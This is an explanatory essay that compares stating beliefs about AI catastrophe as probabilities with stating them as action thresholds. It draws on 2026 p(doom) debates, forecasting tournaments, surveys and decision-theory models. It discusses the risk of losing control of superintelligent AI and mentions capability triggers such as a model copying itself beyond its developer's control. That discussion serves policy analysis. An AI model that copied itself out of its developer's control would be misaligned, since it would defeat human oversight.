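# Stating beliefs about AI risk as action thresholds instead of probabilities

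## Two ways to state a belief about AI risk

On September 8, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that day with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both statements and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by September 10.

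People usually state a belief about AI catastrophe as a probability, as Hubinger does. They can also state it as an action threshold, which names the conditions under which somebody should act. Examples are "require the safeguard if the chance of disaster is above 2%" and "stop the training run if the model passes this test". Action thresholds are appealing because they specify something to do, but unlike a probability, they don't show how likely the speaker thinks the disaster is.

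### Where p(doom) came from

Hubinger's number is a p(doom), a person's degree of belief that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. For years it was shorthand among the forum's readers and some AI researchers. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and senior scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about where the technology was heading.

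The figures that alarmed people in September 2026 were mostly old. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that Hinton had already given a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken the year before of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The audience had changed, and now included lawmakers, investors and millions of people who had never heard anyone put odds on the end of the world.

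The figures don't all measure the same thing. Scribner (2026) explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "doom" can mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Amodei's "really, really badly" covers more outcomes than Hubinger's "kill all humans". The highest estimate Scribner collected was 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, would say only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton called such numbers gut feeling, and people disagree about whether they are good enough to guide decisions.

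Hubinger was fairly exact by these standards, naming an outcome (everyone dies) and a deadline (ten years). According to the British radio station Gaydio, Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low and that the worry is superintelligence, which could arise if AI systems build ever smarter versions of themselves. Even so, "more than 10%" is only a lower bound. Someone could have written it whether they privately thought the risk was 11% or 60%.

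### From a number to something to do

Within days, the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI, Amodei published an essay on "pacing" the most advanced AI development, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they wanted pacing too. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), who followed these events from outside the industry, agreed with Amodei's observations and with many of the concerns but strongly opposed pacing. He preferred that companies release their models' weights for anyone to run.

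Ronacher's reaction shows that a probability alone does not determine what to do. Someone who accepts "more than 10% within a decade" still needs a view of each action's downsides and how much it would help before choosing whether to sign a treaty, slow down, publish the weights or do nothing.

The need for a threshold is easy to overlook when the threshold is already familiar. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison conveys well how large 10% is, but it works because passengers already have a rule against boarding an aeroplane at anything like those odds, so the safety chief only has to supply the probability. No such shared rule exists for AI, and Axios noted that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about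 something without precedent.

Opinion polls show the same gap among the public. The magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In that poll, 27% of voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Perhaps many of the 27% did not mean it very seriously, or saw nothing a government could usefully do. The poll doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a belief about the likelihood of extinction contains no information about remedies.

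Some people who offer a probability are not trying to guide action. A few weeks after Hubinger's post, the economist Tim Harford wrote that people make predictions as small talk, to get attention, to build a reputation and, sometimes, to make better decisions. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubted that swapping p(doom) estimates was a good way to begin serious conversations. An action threshold is of little use as small talk but serves to improve decisions, so it is fair to judge it by how well it does that.

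### Credence, expected value and an example

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Someone with a credence of 10% in a claim considers it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Two careful people can look at the same evidence and have different credences. Holding a credence doesn't require believing that the world could be run many times to see how often disaster occurs.

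Expected value combines credences with stakes. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A raffle ticket with a 1% chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $5. No buyer will ever receive $5, which is the average over many such tickets. By this test, the ticket is worth buying for $3 but not for $8.

The same arithmetic applies to losses. Suppose a regulator can require a safeguard that costs 10 units and halves the chance of an AI accident that would cost 1,000 units. A unit might be a billion dollars, but only the proportions matter. Three advisers estimate the chance of the accident if the regulator does nothing. Ann's credence is 0.5% and Ben's is 5%. Carla, who has read everything they have, will say only that the chance is "between 0.1% and 20%".

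| Adviser | Credence in the loss | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected loss with it | Expected saving minus the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5% | 5 | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| Ben | 5% | 50 | 25 | +15 |
| Carla, low end | 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| Carla, high end | 20% | 200 | 100 | +90 |

The safeguard costs more than its expected benefit given Ann's credence, but its expected benefit is more than twice its cost given Ben's. Carla's range includes some credences that justify buying the safeguard and others that don't, so she can't decide using expected value alone.

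The example is much simpler than reality. All three advisers agree on the size of the loss, the price of the safeguard and how far it reduces the chance of the loss, which is by half. They disagree about only one number. They also treat the loss as finite, so that they can weigh it against a cost, and that is a strong assumption if the loss is everyone's death.

### Break-even probabilities and triggers

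An action threshold is any stated condition under which someone should take a named action, which needn't be drastic. Experts surveyed in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. One might trigger closer scrutiny of an AI system, while another might trigger extra safeguards, a pause in development or a decision about release. They also thought that different types should rest on different measurements, including a model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it, and estimates of the probability and severity of harm. These thresholds take two basic forms, and applying one requires quite different things of a person than applying the other.

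A break-even probability (p*) is the probability of harm at which an action's expected benefit equals its cost. For the regulator's safeguard, p* is 2%, because halving a 2% chance of losing 1,000 units saves an expected 10 units, which is what the safeguard costs. "Act if the chance exceeds 2%" is therefore a sensible rule for anyone who accepts the stakes in the example. The rule doesn't include an estimate of how likely the accident is, so the regulator needs one to compare with the 2% before applying it.

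A trigger is an observable event or measurement that people agree in advance will set off a named action. An example is "Require the safeguard if a test shows that a model can copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control." To apply it, people only have to run the test and read the result, without estimating the chance of an accident. The if-then commitments that AI companies have published, which promise certain safeguards once a model has certain abilities, mostly take this form. People usually still make a judgement about probability when they choose the test, since there would be little point in acting on a result that had no bearing on the chance of harm, but readers may be unable to infer that judgement from the trigger.

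An episode from the Second World War shows how easily the two forms can stand in for each other. Some of the physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set a condition for going on, but accounts of it differ. In a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Nautilus recounts, Compton would proceed only if the calculations put the chance of vaporizing the world below three in a million. That has the form of a break-even probability, whether or not Compton reached it by weighing costs against benefits. In *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself*, an article on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, Compton told Robert Oppenheimer that the bombs must never be made without "a firm and reliable conclusion"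 that they could not explode the air or the sea.

The second condition is closer to a trigger because it depends on a finding and includes no odds. It is a loose trigger, though, because Compton did not say what would make a conclusion firm or who would decide. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later said there had never been a probability of three in a million, because ignition was impossible. Someone with that view could meet Compton's demand for a firm conclusion without giving the number in Buck's story.

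### Statements that resemble thresholds

People easily mistake a threshold for a forecast, especially when it contains a percentage. A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, as Harford relates, advises tying a forecast to an objective measure and a deadline so that people can check it afterwards. Harford gives the example of a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. If Ann tells a journalist that the regulator should act above 2%, and the headline reads "Adviser sees 2% risk of AI disaster", the journalist has turned a threshold into a forecast and reported Ann's credence as four times what it is.

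The word "if" doesn't distinguish an action threshold from a forecast either. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board the day after Hubinger's post, wrote that humanity should expect to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence it builds before alignment methods become more robust. This is a conditional forecast whether or not it uses that word. It implies that building superintelligence that early would be a bad idea, but it doesn't specify an action or when anyone should take it.

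An action threshold also differs from a prediction of one's own behaviour. The regulator may believe that it ought to require the safeguard if the risk exceeds 2%, but expect that it will give in to the industry and wait. These views are consistent, just as someone can resolve to see a doctor if a cough lasts three weeks while suspecting that they won't go. If the regulator does act, its prediction was wrong, but its threshold hasn't changed.

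People can also state policy preferences, which specify what to do but not what that depends on. "Require the safeguard" is one. Another is the view that AI development should be slowed but not stopped, which CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found among Americans in September 2026. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who dislikes p(doom) as a topic of conversation, has suggested that people exchange policy preferences instead. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he proposed asking for "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction". If someone answers "a worldwide ban", a listener learns a good deal about how that person thinks AI works, but not what evidence would persuade them to lift the ban. In the discussion that followed, one participant answered that the existential risk from AI should be kept no higher than roughly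 the background risk of nuclear war. That answer is much closer to a threshold, because it sets a limit on risk without naming a policy.

### The question for Ann, Ben and Carla

Suppose the regulator asks its three advisers when it should act, instead of asking them for probabilities. Ann, Ben and Carla can all sincerely answer "above 2%", although Ben thinks the accident is ten times as likely as Ann does and Carla declines to choose between their estimates. If the regulator asks what should trigger action, they may even agree on a test for models to pass, Ann because she expects no model to pass it for years and Ben because he expects one to pass it by spring. What has the regulator learned from these answers that it could not learn from the probabilities, and what have the advisers hidden from the regulator or from themselves?

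## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe can inform decisions

If somebody could supply a trustworthy probability of the accident, the regulator could simply compare it with 2%. Much of the appeal of thresholds comes from the suspicion that nobody can supply one. Some critics think estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are so poor that governments should ignore them, while defenders of forecasting think an explicit guess is better than a hidden one. Judging between these views requires understanding what a person who says "10%" is claiming.

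### Betting on the end of the world

In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently explained credences through betting. On their account, someone with a credence of 10% in a claim would be willing to buy or sell, at a price of $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. The 10% describes how the person would bet, whether or not it is a good estimate.

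The account does impose one test. Suppose Ann would pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, and $95 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. Someone can sell her both for $105, and she will lose $5 whatever the weather. To avoid this, she has to set two prices that add up to $100. But she could pass this test whether her credence in rain was 0.1%, 10% or 60%, so passing it doesn't show that she knows anything about the weather.

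Bets on extinction have the further problem that nobody would be left to pay or to collect. A ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone by 2036 is worthless to Hubinger, whether his credence is 10% or 90%. Bettors can partly avoid this by reversing the payments: a sceptic gives a worried person $100 now, and the worried person repays it with interest in ten years if everyone is still alive. At an interest rate of 4%, a fair repayment is $148 if there is no risk, about $149.50 if the risk is 1%, and about $164 if it is 10%. However, raising the interest rate to 4.1% adds about as much to the repayment as a 1% risk does, so a 1% credence in extinction would be very hard to detect from the terms of such a loan.

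Ramsey thought that people's credences show in all their actions, not only in wagers, because every action is a kind of bet. Someone who goes to the station bets that a train will run. In the same sense, a regulator bets on whether an accident will happen when it decides whether to require a safeguard. A credence in extinction is therefore meaningful and bears on choices. But we can never use settled bets on extinction to check whether the people who state such credences are good at estimating them.

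### Precedents and theories

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments basing policy on probabilities of AI extinction, though they largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or having a good record, and they argue that none of these is possible for AI extinction. They add that a government must be able to justify a probability to the people whose freedom it restricts. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) applied their argument to the "more than 10%" in Hubinger's post and called that figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She also gave his deadline as 2030, although it was ten years from his post, which is 2036.

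Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. They can define "similar" by city or by age, for example, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the resulting estimates might vary by only about 20%. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides any information about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

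They admit that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and defenders of forecasting emphasize this. Nuclear escalation also has almost no precedents, yet governments have to form a view of it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators confidently predicted that it wouldn't, while the collective forecast on the website Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% about two weeks before the invasion. This is decent evidence that forecasters can make useful predictions with few precedents. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because there have been many invasions and the Ukraine question was settled within three months.

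A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not establish whether people could control such an AI.

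Even a large dataset may not be enough to produce a reliable estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal used a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gave a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction within 50 years. titotal advised readers not to take this figure very seriously. The pattern held over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more, so a slight bend in the curve could make the probability a thousand times smaller.

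### Two forecasters

A forecaster with no precedents and no theory can still point to a good record on other questions. To show why this doesn't help with very small risks, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each answer a long list of questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows all of them and reports them exactly. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly better, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that F gets the better score.

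If an event has a true probability of 0.5%, and F forecasts 0.5% while G forecasts 1%, how much worse G scores on average depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. When the event doesn't happen, F's Brier score is 0.000025 and G's is 0.0001. When it does happen, G scores better because G gave it a higher probability. On average, G's Brier score is worse by 0.000025 and G's logarithmic score by about 0.0015.

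These gaps are tiny, and they arise only on the one question in a hundred where the true probability is below 1%. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, the average gap over all questions is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic score and to ε³ under the Brier score. Luck typically moves a forecaster's score on a single question by about 0.3. Averaging over N questions divides the effect of luck by √N, and F's advantage becomes visible only when that effect is small compared with the gap. This requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of exaggerating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

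This is too strong, because much of the difficulty comes from having F and G answer different questions, so their luck doesn't cancel out. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. About 1,000 of those questions would be about events with true probabilities below 1%. G's answers imply that ten of these events will happen, but on average only five will. An examiner who asked only about one-in-a-million events could detect G's error with even fewer questions. If G says "1%" for 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that outcome had only a 5% chance according to G's own forecasts.

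So people can detect the exaggeration if they can collect forecasts of hundreds of rare events and wait for the outcomes. For AI extinction, the events would also have to be similar enough that skill at predicting them carried over to predicting extinction, and without a reference class, nobody knows which events those are. I think this is a bigger problem than needing hundreds of events.

Underestimates are much easier to penalize than overestimates. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0 and then sees it happen gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this leads unsure forecasters to choose probabilities towards the top of the range they consider plausible. They also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to start forecasting it.

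### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most elaborate exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in late 2022. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament recruited 170 people. Half were superforecasters, who had done well in tournaments on short-term questions, and half were experts on the risks. They first worked alone, submitting forecasts on 59 questions, then discussed the questions within their own group, and finally debated them in mixed groups, where they could revise their forecasts. Because forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored for decades, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts and offered money for persuading others.

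Narayanan and Kapoor give these results for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The probabilities given by a fairly worried expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differ by a factor of at least 100. After months of argument, the organisers reported that "few minds were changed". In a follow-up study, they traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

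*The Returns to Science*, by contrast, treats the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe as the gold standard, while granting that they may be wrong. The table can also inform decisions about AI. If an action against AI extinction had a break-even probability of 2%, the median expert's estimate would justify it and the median superforecaster's would not, so the tournament couldn't settle whether to take it. If the break-even probability were 0.1%, both medians would justify the action despite the eightfold difference between them.

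### Percentages and "1 in X"

The organisers produced a much larger gap than the one between experts and superforecasters by changing how they asked for estimates. Their report, as quoted by titotal, describes a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimates by 2100 were 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers first gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median estimates were now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, the latter 600,000 times lower than the original 2%.

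titotal puts this down to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain people to stay close to whatever number they have just met. The lightning example may have pulled the estimates down, but the percentage format may equally have pulled them up, since people rarely use percentages below 1%. At least one set of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

The result warrants caution. AI Impacts notes in the *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers that, as far as it knows, the effect has been observed only once. The organisers also changed the format and the examples together, so nobody can tell which mattered. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents mean a minuscule chance when they write "5%", because someone who thought the risk was 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar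 to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who haven't, whereas exposure to other rare events ought to have lowered their numbers. These points are fair for researchers but less reassuring about polls of the public, where a format and a few examples might move the typical answer across the regulator's 2%.

### Whether bad numbers favour doing nothing

Even if the numbers are this poor, it doesn't follow that governments should ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor need their premise about legitimacy to reach that conclusion. A government that restricts what people do owes them an explanation, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't, because listeners are free to ignore the odds. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly,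 which would burden companies and people who benefit from open models. They don't object to companies using extinction forecasts for their own decisions.

Readers commenting on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say it is low enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgement about probabilities. AI Impacts similarly argues that a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is already betting on guesses about benefits and harms. On this view, refusing to write those guesses down only makes them harder to criticize.

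Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof is unequal, because those who want to restrict freedom must justify the estimate behind the restriction. That is a moral rule about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, and people can reject it without disputing any forecast. The people whom an AI accident would kill did not consent to the risk, so one could equally ask the developer to justify a low estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to choose policies that do some good across a wide range of estimates, including a negligible one.

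Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about how officials read the numbers seems to me harder to answer. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. They disagree with Khan about how large a chance of extinction counts as small, and a more accurate forecast would not resolve that.

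### Asking for a number and asking for an action

Most surveys of AI researchers have asked for probabilities. In 2023, AI Impacts heard back from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues, 15% of those it contacted. It asked about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. An article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts answers that its invitation didn't mention risk, and that researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. But it concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and makes the modest claim that the result refutes the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

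Newer surveys include questions that are more useful for decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

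Splitting the estimate this way partly answers an objection that another reader raised with Narayanan and Kapoor. AI risk has no obvious baseline like the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody does anything, because people create the whole risk and companies work on controlling their systems anyway in order to sell them. A single p(doom) therefore doesn't show what the person giving it assumes everyone else will do. Even so, the difference between 2% and 10% doesn't measure the benefit of slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because the technical problems are hard, and that world could differ in many ways from one where governments had held progress back.

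*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 US national security practitioners between April and July 2026, asking for both the probability of an AI catastrophe and the highest probability they would accept. The foreword presents the project as a search for AI's equivalent of the number attributed to Arthur Compton. A press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), describes the catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people, and the acceptable level as the one respondents would set for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable.

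One advantage of asking the same person for both numbers is that someone who inflates every small probability may inflate the limit too, so the comparison between the two could still hold. The 61% is still a rough guide to opinion among officials, because the researchers recruited through professional networks and may have attracted people who already cared about AI risk. The numbers were also easy to misreport. The report gives 33% as the median probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but the press release says "33% expected that scenario to occur", which would mean that a third of the respondents thought it likely.

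Other researchers have surveyed the field without asking for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and heard "a very different story" from the usual one about existential threats. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%, so these percentages may not represent the field.

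*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers asked favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Support for a fairly drastic action was therefore common among the researchers who took part. The result doesn't establish a rise from the earlier figure of four in ten, because the questions were different, and someone can oppose going as fast as possible without wanting to slow down.

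Wanting to slow AI development doesn't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. A researcher might want to slow down because of job losses or misinformation, and have a p(doom) of nearly zero. The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote of "a real risk" that AI would outpace people's ability to control it, but gave no number, which presumably made it easier for people with very different estimates to sign.

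Asking people which actions they support does not by itself reveal how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may favour a slowdown because they expect it to have few drawbacks, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose one because they expect a less careful rival to take the lead. Inferring their probabilities from their answers requires knowing how high the risk would have to be to justify a slowdown, given the benefits and drawbacks each person expects from it.

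## The probability at which an action becomes worthwhile

How high a risk has to be to justify an action depends on what the action costs, how much of the risk it removes and how bad the disaster would be. Suppose an action costs C and removes a share e of the risk of a disaster that would cause a loss of L. If the probability of the disaster is p, the expected loss is pL without the action and (1 − e)pL with it, so the action saves an expected epL. This is more than C whenever p is higher than

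p* = C / (eL).

For the regulator's safeguard, p* is 10/(0.5 × 1,000) = 2%, which lies between Ann's credence of 0.5% and Ben's of 5%. The threshold would rise to 4% if the safeguard cost twice as much or removed only a quarter of the risk, and it would fall to 0.2% if the accident were ten times as bad. None of these changes would give Ann or Ben a reason to revise their credence in the accident.

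### Weather forecasts and blood clots

Meteorologists have long used the simplest version of the formula, in which a precaution prevents the whole loss and p* is C/L. *Predictability and economic value* traces this "cost-loss model" to work by Ångström in 1922 and gives ice on a road as an example of an event people might pay to protect against. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) consider a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. It is worth taking whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

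A council that uses this rule to decide when to grit its roads will sometimes grit unnecessarily and sometimes leave them untreated on an icy night. But if the forecasts are reliable, over many nights it will spend less than it would with any other threshold. A regulator facing a single possible extinction can't rely on results averaging out in this way. It can still use the formula to keep its decisions consistent, but it has less reason to be indifferent between a sure loss and a gamble with the same average loss.

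Medical treatment is a closer analogue, because treatments are imperfect and can do harm. In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the probability of disease above which a treatment's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adapts their model to patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. In the trial it uses, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those taking the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The paper puts the drug's added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. For a patient who considers a major bleed as bad as another clot, the drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot without it is above 5.9% (4.8%/0.812).

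Most patients think a bleed is about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, so their threshold is 0.3%. Two patients could therefore believe the same trial, have the same 3% risk of another clot, and rightly make opposite decisions. The regulator's L also rests on an implicit judgement of this kind, because somebody had to decide how bad an accident is compared with the price of preventing it.

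### A menu of four options

So far, the regulator has had to choose between the safeguard and nothing. Suppose it can instead pay 0.2 units to monitor AI systems for early signs of trouble, which removes 10% of the risk, or 90 units to pause development, which removes 90%. It can choose only one option, and it wants to minimize the option's cost plus the remaining expected loss.

| Option | Cost | Share of risk removed | Total expected cost | Best when p is |
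|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 1,000p | Below 0.2% |
| Monitoring | 0.2 | 10% | 0.2 + 900p | 0.2% to 2.45% |
| Safeguard | 10 | 50% | 10 + 500p | 2.45% to 20% |
| Pause | 90 | 90% | 90 + 100p | Above 20% |

Each option's threshold comes from comparing it with the next cheaper option. The safeguard costs 9.8 units more than monitoring and removes a further 40% of the risk, so it becomes the better choice at 9.8/400, or 2.45%. Its threshold used to be 2%, and it rose even though the safeguard's cost and effect didn't change. At a credence of 2.2%, the safeguard still has a lower total expected cost (21) than doing nothing (22), but monitoring has the lowest (20). Ann, who wanted to do nothing, should now choose monitoring, while Ben should still choose the safeguard.

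The effect is larger for the pause, which is worthwhile above 10% when compared with doing nothing but only above 20% when compared with the safeguard. If one adviser says "pause above 10%" and another says "pause above 20%", they may agree about every fact and be comparing the pause with different alternatives. An option can also be better than doing nothing without ever being the best choice. If the safeguard cost 50 units, it would still be better than doing nothing at any probability above 10%, but at every probability either monitoring or the pause would be better than the safeguard.

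*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows that when doctors can also order a diagnostic test, there are two thresholds for the probability of disease instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the higher one. The test is worth its risks only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

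### Deciding without an estimate

People who refuse to estimate p can still calculate p* and ask whether the risk is obviously above or below it. Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 guidance on analysing regulations, recommends this when an agency can't put a value on some important benefit. The agency works out the smallest benefit that would justify the rule's cost, then considers whether the real benefit is likely to be larger. Officials call this break-even or threshold analysis.

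The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied this method in 2011 to the extra $75 billion or so that the United States was spending each year on homeland security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They assumed that the spending reduced the risk by 45% and that each attack would be on the scale of the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, with losses they valued at $100 million. The spending would be worthwhile only if there would otherwise be at least 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day. Even without a good forecast of terrorism, it is clear that the actual number would be lower.

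The method worked because the break-even rate was far from anything plausible, and that depended on the size of the attack. If a nuclear bomb in a city cost $5 trillion, the same spending would break even at one such attack every 30 years. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the risk is higher or lower than that, so the calculation would clarify their disagreement without settling it. The same is true of most arguments about AI catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists deciding how much risk to accept as an open problem.

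### How much risk growth is worth

Some economists have tried to calculate an acceptable risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines a society deciding whether to use an AI that would greatly speed up economic growth but might kill everyone as soon as people switched it on. Using the AI creates the risk instead of reducing it, so society should go ahead if the risk is *below* the threshold. If U₀ is the total welfare people can expect without the AI and U₁ is what they can expect if it works, taking a risk of δ is better when (1 − δ)U₁ > U₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − U₀/U₁. For example, if the AI would raise total welfare by a quarter if it works, people should accept a risk of up to 20%.

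The acceptable risk then depends almost entirely on how much better growth makes people's lives. Economists use a number, γ, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, without limit, but if γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling. Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is now worth six times a year's consumption. With a γ of 2, this puts a person's welfare today at 6 on a scale whose ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would improve a year of life by only a sixth. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of the total gain anyway, and the other half justifies a risk of at most 7.1%.

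Jones gives these figures for the highest acceptable risk of extinction:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same, with mortality halved | Infinite wealth | The same, with mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

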